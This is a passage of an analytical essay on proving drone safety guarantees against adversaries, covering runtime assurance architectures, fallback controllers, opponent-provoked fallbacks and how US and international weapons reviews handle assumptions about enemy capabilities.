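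Randomizing the limits makes an attack a gamble for the opponent. Suppose the owners secretly give half their drones a radar good enough to escape a 60 m/s pursuer. If a capture is worth 100, an opponent with a 50 m/s pursuer now expects to gain 50 from an attack, so he stays away if attacking costs him more than that. As when the defenders drew lots, this works even if he knows the odds, provided he doesn't know which drones have the better radar. Randomizing no longer helps if he builds a pursuer much faster than 60 m/s.

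Evidence from machine learning on whether randomization helps the defender is mixed. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that it made spam filters and intrusion detectors harder to evade. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that an attacker can often find one input that works for most of the random choices, and *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. Repeated attempts are less of a concern when the opponent loses an aircraft with each failure than when he only has to send another email.

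Keeping a limit secret protects a fleet only until the opponent learns it. Because all the drones share the same limit, they then all lose that protection at the same time. Designers should therefore prove the guarantee as if the opponent already knew the limit, and treat secrecy as extra protection.

A design that fails gradually doesn't need to be kept secret. Suppose the drone sends one photograph every 6 s while it flees. A 46 m/s pursuer can't stop it from sending ten photographs, and a 48 m/s pursuer can't stop it from sending the first nine. If the opponent mainly wants to stop the photographs, a slightly faster aircraft therefore helps him very little, even if he knows the design exactly. But if he wants the drone itself, he gets it as soon as his aircraft is fast enough to catch it within his 60 s.

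Making it hard or risky to leave the envelope is the only response that can work better when the opponent knows about it. The owners might fly only where a second pursuer would have to pass their air defenses, and let the enemy find out. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can sometimes reduce a threat by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. In their example, an attacker who can research both plans beforehand finds 28% of the time that neither will work, and gives up.

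But the cost has to matter to the opponent. The owner of a one-way attack drone has already accepted its loss, and a government may pay far more than a drone is worth to prove that it can catch one. An opponent may also leave the envelope just to make the drone abandon its mission, a problem covered in the next section.

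## Falling back to a verified controller when an assumption breaks

A drone can check some of the assumptions in its proof while it flies. For instance, it can measure a pursuer's speed, and if the pursuer is faster than the assumed limit, software can switch from the mission controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. This method, called runtime assurance, also lets engineers fly controllers that nobody can verify, such as large neural networks, because the proof has to cover only the simpler controller and the software that decides when to use it.

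### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, has four parts: an untrusted controller that flies the mission, a monitor that tracks the aircraft's state and the commands, a fallback controller with a verified maneuver ready, and switching logic that decides which controller's command reaches the engines. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so its developers can change it without repeating the verification.

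The fallback can be simple because it only has to keep the aircraft safe. For the fleeing drone, it could be the rule "turn directly away from the pursuer and fly straight". The untrusted controller might be a network that has learned to photograph bridges while avoiding other aircraft.

A fallback maneuver usually has to end in a safe state. A car can brake to a stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from its neighbor. Engineers verify these end states beforehand. During operation, the monitor simulates the fallback maneuver and checks that it reaches one of them without breaking a limit on the way.

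Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can even replace the advance proof of the fallback. If the fallback proposes an unsafe plan, the aircraft can keep following the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Against an opponent, though, an old plan stays safe only if the check covered everything the opponent could do in response.

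### When to switch

The monitor must switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe, which may be long before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

The fallback's safe set *S* contains only the states from which this particular maneuver works. If nobody else can influence the system, the monitor only has to predict one state. The version of Simplex in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) allows the untrusted command if the next state would be in *S*, and otherwise replaces it with the fallback's command.

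With an opponent and a delay, there are many possible next states. Let *R*(*x*, *d*) be all the states that the two sides could reach from *x* within *d* seconds, where *d* covers the time needed to measure, compute and change course. The untrusted controller may keep control only while

*R*(*x*, *d*) ⊆ *S*

Against a 40 m/s pursuer, the drone's straight escape works if it starts more than 620 m away. If the drone takes 0.5 s to respond and the two aircraft are flying straight at each other at a combined 70 m/s, the gap shrinks by 35 m before the escape begins, so the monitor has to switch at 655 m. The drone detects the pursuer at 1,000 m, which leaves the untrusted controller at least 4.9 s. If the drone also needs 5 s to turn round, the threshold rises by 150 m to 805 m, and the untrusted controller may have only 2.8 s.

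The switching logic also needs a rule for giving control back. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a release condition holds, such as the pursuer giving up. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which can make it switch back and forth between controllers and wear out its actuators.

### Replacing a command or adjusting it

Simplex replaces the untrusted command completely, whereas a filter, such as one based on the barrier functions described earlier, picks the safe command closest to it. Suppose the untrusted controller commands the drone to fly at the pursuer when he is 640 m away. Flying across his path instead shortens the distance between them by at most 20 m in half a second, so a filter could turn the drone sideways and still keep the 620 m it needs. At 620 m, the only safe command is to fly directly away.

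Against a faster pursuer, a filter soon has to do the same thing as a full switch to the verified controller. A filter is more useful near a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude, because an aircraft can fly along the limit indefinitely.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

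Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have left if it began the fallback maneuver now, and β controls how early the fallback has an effect. If β is 0.1 per metre, the fallback makes up 5% of the command when *h* is 30 m, 37% at 10 m and 100% at zero. Blending needs less computation than searching for the closest safe command. It works well for quantities such as roll rate, but an equal blend of commands to fly toward the opponent and away from it would make the drone stand still.

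### When the fallback relies on the broken assumption

If the pursuer flies at 60 m/s instead of the assumed 40, the drone needs a head start of 1,820 m, but the monitor still switches at 655 m. The pursuer catches the drone about 20 s later, even though the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as designed. The switching threshold and the fallback's proof both depend on the 40 m/s limit, so one wrong estimate makes both invalid.

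Runtime assurance handles the untrusted controller's mistakes well, but it handles mistakes in the envelope only if something checks the envelope. A monitor of the drone's own state only compares its position, speed or fuel with fixed limits, so engineers can add an assumption monitor that checks whether those limits are still right, for example by measuring the pursuer's speed.

An assumption monitor can save the drone from a 44 m/s pursuer if it measures his speed within 1.4 s of detecting him at 1,000 m. At that speed, the fallback needs 860 m of separation, or 897 m with the delay. Without the measurement, the drone turns away at 655 m and he catches it about 43 s later. If he flies faster than about 45.7 m/s, even an immediate measurement at 1,000 m is too late.

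He can also hide his speed. If he approaches at 40 m/s and accelerates to 60 once the drone has turned away at 620 m, he catches it 20 s later. The monitor detects the higher speed immediately, when it is already too late. Other assumptions differ in how much warning they give:

| Assumption about the chase | What the drone observes if it fails | Does the warning come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| He flies at 40 m/s or less | A higher speed | Up to about 45.7 m/s, if he shows it early |
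| He gives up within 60 s | He is still following after 60 s | Only if the drone fled early: the gap is 400 m if it fled from 1,000 m, but 20 m if it fled from 620 m |
| The radar reports him at 1,000 m | A first report at 500 m | No, because the fallback needs 620 m |
| The radar misses nobody | Nothing until he attacks | No |
| Satellite positions are genuine | Disagreement with the camera | Probably if the position jumps, but a slow drift can look like ordinary error |

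Faults in the drone's own equipment are easier to detect, because no one is trying to hide them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that its data stay within a reasonable range. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts between components, so that the system can use uncertified controllers while still satisfying the contracts.

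A drone that detects a broken assumption still has to choose what to do next. The automatic system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground must not start its maneuver if equipment it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling this fallback is sensible when a pilot can take over, but on an uncrewed drone it leaves only the unverified controller.

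### Runtime assurance in fighters

That system, called Auto GCAS, is the best evidence that runtime assurance works. It continually predicts the path of a single maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and starts the maneuver when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

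Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, adds that such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and that the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

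The designers of Auto GCAS put preventing collisions last among its main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to its acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 s remains before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

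They can leave so little margin because the ground doesn't react. But AFRL says the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map to locate the ground, and an opponent can interfere with GPS.

Air combat is a harder test. In September 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. An officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 s, so a 0.5 s delay in a safety system would use up nearly half the available time.

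According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, two pilots were on board during the preparatory flights and never had to take control from the software. These flights are therefore better evidence about the software than about the fallback. In early simulations the software had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers added one before the live flights. The magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights, but Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights in total, so it is unclear how many flights included a dogfight. The Air Force has kept the results secret.

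Singletary and colleagues tested a safety system on the same aircraft in September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break its limits, and the system passed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In another test, the load was limited to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went outside this range by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late. The drone's extra 35 m allows for the same kind of delay.

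The pilot was a good stand-in for the worst possible untrusted controller. But he was flying the protected aircraft, and the limits covered only that aircraft's load, altitude and position, so the tests don't show how the system would perform against a hostile aircraft that flies faster than the system's designers assumed.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network rejoins a formation. The safety system would be tested with a scripted controller as well as with the network. This is sensible because a well-behaved network might never trigger the fallback.

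### Standards and official guidance

ASTM's industry standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes how to build such systems for aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasoning behind the revision, though the title of the version they discuss mentions only unmanned aircraft.

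Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the standard's architecture with an aircraft that must avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Their example includes no opponent trying to trigger the fallback, so a military buyer could reuse the architecture but would have to work out separately what a hostile aircraft might do.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can guide the system to a fail-safe condition. It warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time. It also lists the extra computation and the work of verifying the monitor as difficulties. For the drone in this simple chase, the boundary is one number, 655 m. If the engineers add wind, altitude, turning and a second pursuer, they have to compute a boundary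 in many variables, which the grid solvers could not do.

It also claims that runtime assurance adds a defense against adversaries by countering corrupted code, verifying commands and providing redundant control. This is plausible for attacks on the drone's own software, but none of these measures helps against a faster aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the additional components give cyber attackers more targets.

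The guidebook discusses runtime assurance as a way to carry out tests. On a test range, a drone that behaves oddly can land, and someone will collect it.

### What counts as safe in combat

In combat, the usual safe end states may be dangerous. A drone that lands may fall into enemy hands, and a vehicle that stops becomes an easy target. If a drone circles in place, a 40 m/s pursuer 1,000 m away reaches it in about 25 s. Withdrawing may save the drone but leave troops without the pictures they were relying on. Holding fire is usually the safe choice for an attacking weapon, but a ship's defensive gun that holds fire may let a missile through.

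Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the mission and on who would be harmed by a mistake. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters focus on protecting the vehicle, for example from collisions. Its monitor checks whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a command, which includes reaching the remaining checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within the remaining budget. A drone could use a similar check to reject a detour that would leave too little fuel to film the bridge. But its owners have to decide in advance whether survival or the film matters more, in case a pursuer forces the drone to choose.

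### Fallbacks that the opponent provokes

An opponent who knows the switching rule can use it to control the drone. Suppose the fallback stays on for 60 s once triggered. When the opponent approaches to 655 m, the drone turns and flies 1,800 m away, then needs another minute to return, even though he turned back after a few seconds. If the drone has fuel for 20 minutes, ten such approaches use up the whole flight. The opponent can do this with an unarmed aircraft, or without any aircraft if he can forge a radar echo.

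An unlatched fallback lets the drone return sooner, but the pursuer can then keep it at least 655 m away by circling over the bridge. He can also choose where the drone goes, because it always flies directly away from him. If he approaches from the east, it flies west, perhaps toward a second pursuer or out of its permitted area.

The opponent's feints may even lead the owners to turn the protection off. One pilot interviewed about Auto GCAS said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. Drone operators who have lost a week of missions to feints might do the same, and the opponent could then attack in earnest. This is a guess, but it fits what Hobbs and colleagues report about how quickly false alarms erode trust.

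The owners can make feints less effective. Auto GCAS has a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying. For missions that matter more than the drone, a drone could have a similar setting that lets an approaching aircraft get closer before the drone reacts. The owners then accept a higher risk of losing the drone, and an opponent who can't see the setting doesn't know whether a feint will work. A filter also helps if there is room to go around the opponent, since the drone can continue its mission at a safe distance instead of fleeing.

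### Several fallbacks

Designers can also prepare several fallbacks, so that a weaker guarantee remains when a stronger one fails. Each fallback in the table starts when the nearest pursuer is 620 m away. Sending the photographs takes 10 s, and erasing the encryption keys takes 1 s.

| Fallback | What it guarantees | Assumptions about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight away | The drone survives | He is alone, flies at less than 40 m/s and gives up within 60 s |
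| Send the photographs while fleeing | The owners get the pictures | He is alone, flies at less than 90 m/s and doesn't jam the radio |
| Erase the keys | He can't read the drone's messages | All pursuers fly at less than 570 m/s |

The 60 m/s pursuer who defeated the first fallback can't stop the other two. Erasing the keys works against any number of pursuers, even if the drone is flying straight toward one.

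If the drone waits for proof that the first fallback has failed, the next may start too late. So it should start sending the photographs as soon as it turns to flee, since little is lost if it escapes anyway. It can do both at once, so it doesn't need to determine which assumption is false.

When fallbacks conflict, the drone needs an order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. It might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid the ground. An integrated design can look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Near the edge of the fleeing drone's permitted area, there may be no such maneuver, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether the drone should cross the boundary or let the pursuer catch it.

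Erasing the keys needs a different rule because the drone can't undo it. If the drone erases them when a pursuer comes within 200 m during a chase, with the same 0.5 s delay, it finishes in time against anyone flying at up to 150 m/s. A larger distance would cover faster pursuers but would also let an opponent end the mission from farther away.

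## Who certifies the assumptions: weapons approval and legal review

A series of officials must approve an armed drone before it is used in war. Most of them rely on an estimate of what the enemy can do, and each certifies something slightly different. The published US rules don't require any of them to state that the real opponent falls within the assumed limits.

Suppose the fleeing drone carries a missile that it can aim and fire at enemy radars by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It needs 5 s to turn round, so with 1,000 m of warning it survives a 60 s chase only if the pursuer flies slower than 43.8 m/s. Intelligence analysts think the pursuer probably flies at no more than 40 m/s.

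### The US directive and its exceptions

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons from the first section, and they may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank analysis, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No replacement seems to have been published by early November, two months after the September 3 deadline. The January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists as the most recent, is therefore probably still in force, though there may be a newer, unpublished one.

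That version calls for sufficient confidence that weapons will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The 2012 version stopped at "adversaries". The added words loosely bound the opponent by excluding countermeasures that an enemy couldn't realistically take. But the clause contains no speeds or other numbers, and it doesn't name anyone to decide what an enemy would find practicable. Fitting a larger battery to a pursuer clearly qualifies, and fitting a new engine might if the enemy has a year to do it.

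Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, according to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers check, among other things, that the tests accounted for possible enemy actions.

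The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or saturation attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles under the same two conditions
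- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 defense act. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, but the second exemption covers defenses against saturation attacks, and the guarantees for those defenses depend on unreliable estimates of how many attackers will come.

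According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon or cover science and technology work. A laboratory could therefore choose an envelope and prove a theorem about it years before any senior official looked at either.

Review also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other machines, as well as drones and missiles. Reviewers of such software would have to consider an enemy who feeds it false sensor reports, which requires a different envelope from the one for a chase. Two Senate bills, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* and S. 4697, would put definitions into law. The Pentagon can rewrite a definition in its own directive, but it would need Congress to change one in a statute.

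### How an estimate loses its doubts

On its way to approval, the 40 m/s estimate passes through many hands:

| Step | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat estimate | Intelligence analysts and the agency that validates their report | The estimate fits the available intelligence |
| Requirement | The military service that wants the drone | A drone that escapes a 40 m/s pursuer is worth buying |
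| Test plan | The program's test managers and, for major programs, the Pentagon's director of operational testing | The tests will show whether the drone meets the requirement |
| Assurance case | The developer and the program's engineers | The evidence supports the claims about the drone |
| Legal review | A military or department lawyer | The law permits the weapon in its intended use |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Development or fielding may go ahead |

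Suppose the analysts write that the pursuer's top speed is "probably 36 to 40 m/s". The service needs a single number for its requirement, so it picks 40. The test managers hire a target aircraft that flies at 40 m/s, and the drone escapes it every time. The engineers report that the drone meets its requirement against the validated threat, and the senior reviewers approve it. Everyone has done the job properly, but the analysts' uncertainty was lost when the service chose a single number.

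A reviewer could identify this uncertainty by asking how likely the pursuer is to fly faster than 43.8 m/s. The analysts never had to answer that question because the limit comes from the proof, which the engineers finished after the analysts had written their estimate.

### Threat reports and intelligence parameters

US program managers traditionally rely on a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report for a description of enemy threats. Analysts tailor each report to one program and assemble it from standard threat modules that project enemy capabilities up to about 20 years ahead. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the reports for the largest programs, and the military services validate those for smaller ones. Validators check each report against current intelligence, but they can't check its projections against aircraft that nobody has seen fly.

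The program also chooses critical intelligence parameters, which are enemy capabilities that could seriously reduce the weapon's effectiveness or survivability if they crossed a stated threshold. Analysts watch for a breach and notify the program, which then has to reconsider the design, the tactics or the whole project. (The Pentagon began to dismantle its joint requirements system in 2025, so the procedure may change.)

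The inverse analysis described earlier, which finds the largest envelope a system can handle, gives the number to use for such a parameter, which is 43.8 m/s for the drone. But if the program sets its threshold there, analysts will report a breach only when the guarantee has already failed. A lower threshold, such as 42 m/s, leaves some time to react. Counting prototypes would also help, since an Iranian one gave more than two years' warning of Russia's Geran-4.

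Separate thresholds for a pursuer's speed and endurance can miss a combination of changes. Suppose the program sets the thresholds at 43 m/s and 80 s. The drone escapes a pursuer who flies at 43 m/s for 60 s, and it escapes one who flies at 40 m/s for 80 s. But a pursuer who can fly at 43 m/s for 80 s catches it after about 64 s without exceeding either threshold. The program should instead have analysts multiply the pursuer's speed advantage over the drone by the pursuer's endurance and watch whether the result approaches 830 m.

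Behavioral assumptions are much harder to turn into parameters. If an enemy commander sends two pursuers instead of one, the drone's operators may not find out until they lose the drone.

### The proof as part of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, secure or otherwise fit for its purpose. Engineers start with a broad claim, break it into smaller ones, and support each with evidence. The Department of Defense guidebook treats formal verification as one source of this evidence, alongside test results. It says a formal proof covers all circumstances "defined by the specification", but warns that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. It also lists as drawbacks the need for specialists and the amount of computation needed to verify large systems.

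The top claim for the drone might be that it survives pursuit by enemy aircraft. The proof supports one part of this claim, that a drone with the stated speed and turning time escapes any pursuer in the envelope. Flight trials support those two figures, and radar trials support detection at 1,000 m. The threat report has to support the remaining part, that enemy aircraft fall within the envelope.

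Engineers should also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. One obvious defeater here is that the enemy has a pursuer that flies at 50 m/s. The developer can't answer it, and may not have the clearance to read the report that contains the answer. The entry should then be "unanswered" or the name of an intelligence officer who has answered it.

The guidebook acknowledges that it is difficult to say how much confidence a whole assurance case deserves. The drone's guarantee depends on five assumptions about the chase: the pursuer's speed, his endurance, his being alone, detection at 1,000 m and open air ahead. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is only 59%. If they are dependent in the worst possible way, it is 50%. A reviewer who sees five entries marked "high confidence" could easily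 miss how much lower the combined probability is.

The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61 comes close to requiring an official to approve the assumed opponent. It requires every model that supports a Pentagon decision to be verified, validated and accredited for a specific use. The instruction defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. A pursuer that may fly in any direction at up to 40 m/s fits that definition. If the senior reviewers rely on the proof, someone should have to accredit the pursuer in it. That official will have little to validate the pursuer against, but will at least have to look at it separately from the drone.

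Testing also depends on assumptions about the enemy. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which people or software play the enemy, but notes that the testers' assumptions may not match real threats. It also recommends testing after fielding, because many of the worst failures are very rare. Operators can then use real encounters to update the case.

The directive already requires some monitoring after fielding. The military organization that owns the weapon has to notice when a change in its design or operating environment calls for more tests. But this monitoring is meant to ensure that the weapon still avoids unintended engagements and resists interference by unauthorized parties. The rule covers an enemy who jams the drone's control link. A faster pursuer also changes the operating environment, but if he only shoots the drone down, he neither causes an unintended engagement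 nor interferes with its controls.

### What the lawyers review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. It binds the more than 170 states party to the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States never ratified the protocol, but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974. US lawyers mainly ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate.

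In their 1987 commentary on the protocol, lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross interpreted the standard as the weapon's normal use, as the state anticipates it at the time of the review. They did not expect states to foresee every possible misuse, which is reasonable because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully. But a lawyer applying this standard considers how soldiers will typically use the drone, whereas the proof covers every opponent in the envelope, including ones nobody expects to meet.

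The two reviews can also reach opposite results. A drone that escapes every pursuer is still unlawful if nobody can aim its missile at military targets reliably enough to spare civilians, while a drone that loses every chase may be lawful.

The opponent matters to the legal review when he can redirect the weapon's harm toward civilians. Suppose trials show that a drone's missile mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military radar once in 1,000 launches. The enemy then puts cheap transmitters that copy the radar's signal on the roofs of apartment blocks, and the missile hits the apartments most of the time. The enemy breaks the law by using civilians this way, but the drone's owners still have to take precautions to spare them. If the enemy has used this trick before, a reviewer should probably count it as part of the weapon's expected use. If he hasn't, the review may rest on the one-in-1,000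 figure, which doesn't measure the risk from deliberate deception.

A proof could help the lawyer most with own-side properties, such as the limits on area and flight time discussed earlier. If the drone provably can't operate its missile outside a certain area, the lawyer can look at which civilians live there without knowing much about the enemy.

Article 36 also sets no date for a second review. Many lawyers would want one after a significant change to the weapon, but a change in the enemy's tactics is less likely to prompt one because the weapon stays the same.

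Parties to the protocol organize their reviews differently. In Sweden, a government-appointed delegation has examined weapons projects since 1974. Its members include lawyers and specialists in military affairs, medicine and weapons technology, and they can ask for design changes. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine center review a weapon at several stages of its purchase and consult technical experts. A mixed group like Sweden's seems better placed to question an engineer's claim about a pursuer's top speed. But the legal duty in both countries is to determine whether the weapon is lawful, so neither group has to certify the assumed bounds on an opponent.

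In 2023, the US State Department published a political declaration on military AI that isn't legally binding. It asks states to give military AI systems explicit, well-defined uses and to test them within those uses. The Department of Defense guidebook says 58 states have endorsed the declaration. Russia, China, Iran and India are not among them.

A United Nations group of government experts in Geneva has also been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly to hold additional consultations in New York, and Russia voted against.

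The Geneva drafts of 2024 and 2025 dealt largely with human control and with limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. A state could prove that a weapon respects some of these limits without assuming much about its enemy. A treaty that requires states to disclose their envelopes is harder to imagine, because each envelope would amount to a list of ways to defeat the weapon.

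### What GAO found, and what the Pentagon is speeding up

GAO's October 14, 2026 report covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The report gives an idea of how many people are available to check assumptions about an opponent, although it doesn't examine any such assumptions itself.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter.

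GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, and that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets. Those tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

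Ten of the department's 378 reported AI uses are too few to show how common these gaps are. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. A team that has identified risks may also have looked harder than one that hasn't. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for an opponent envelope, because without monitoring nobody will notice that the enemy has left it.

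Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to approve some weapons faster. On September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that stop drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals. They must also reuse existing documents when another commander faces the same threat. Anyone who rejects a request has to explain why in writing. (Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so some details may differ.)

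Opponent assumptions go out of date, so time-limited approvals would suit them well. Reusing documents is riskier. A commander near the front facing propeller drones and one near Kyiv facing jets might both report "Russian attack drones", but an interceptor approved for the first may be too slow for the second. Somebody has to check within 10 days that the threat is the same, which isn't much time.

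The memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That rule makes sense for a safety review, which is mostly about dangers to the weapon's users and bystanders, but it would be a bad rule for a guarantee against an opponent, because the opponent can change while the weapon stays the same.

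### Who could vouch for the opponent

Five groups might certify an envelope, and each lacks something:

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the drone and the exact limits of the proof | Wants to sell the drone | May see the requirement but not the intelligence behind it |
| Independent tester | Knows how the drone performs in trials | Good, if the buyer doesn't control the testing | Usually sees the threat report |
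| Intelligence agency | Knows the enemy's machines better than his plans | Gains nothing from the sale, but fears underestimating the enemy | Best |
| Legal adviser | Knows the law and the intended use | Fairly good, though employed by the same department | Depends on what the program provides |
| Commander | Knows the mission and the local enemy | Needs the weapon, but his own forces suffer if it fails | Sees recent reports but rarely the proof |

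A developer's refusal to vouch for a system is more informative than its approval, because a refusal costs it business. Anthropic, an AI company, would not let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But even a candid developer knows only its own product and can't say how fast an enemy aircraft flies.

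Testers know more about the enemy as long as they stay independent. On September 30, Hegseth gave one small office a central role in the Pentagon's strategy, spending and purchasing for autonomous systems. In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig interprets this role as also letting the office influence testing priorities. That falls short of control, and tests may well go faster if one office coordinates them. But an office that has to field drones quickly has little reason to start by testing them against the pursuer most likely to catch them.

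The intelligence agency is the natural choice to certify the opponent's physical limits, but people rarely blame analysts for overestimating an enemy. If analysts had to guarantee an upper limit on the pursuer's speed, they might cautiously write 60 m/s, and the drone would have no guarantee left. It would be better to ask them how likely the pursuer is to exceed 43.8 m/s before a certain date, and to track the accuracy of their answers over the years.

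Lawyers should rely on the envelope rather than certify it, but they can insist on seeing it before they decide what counts as expected use.

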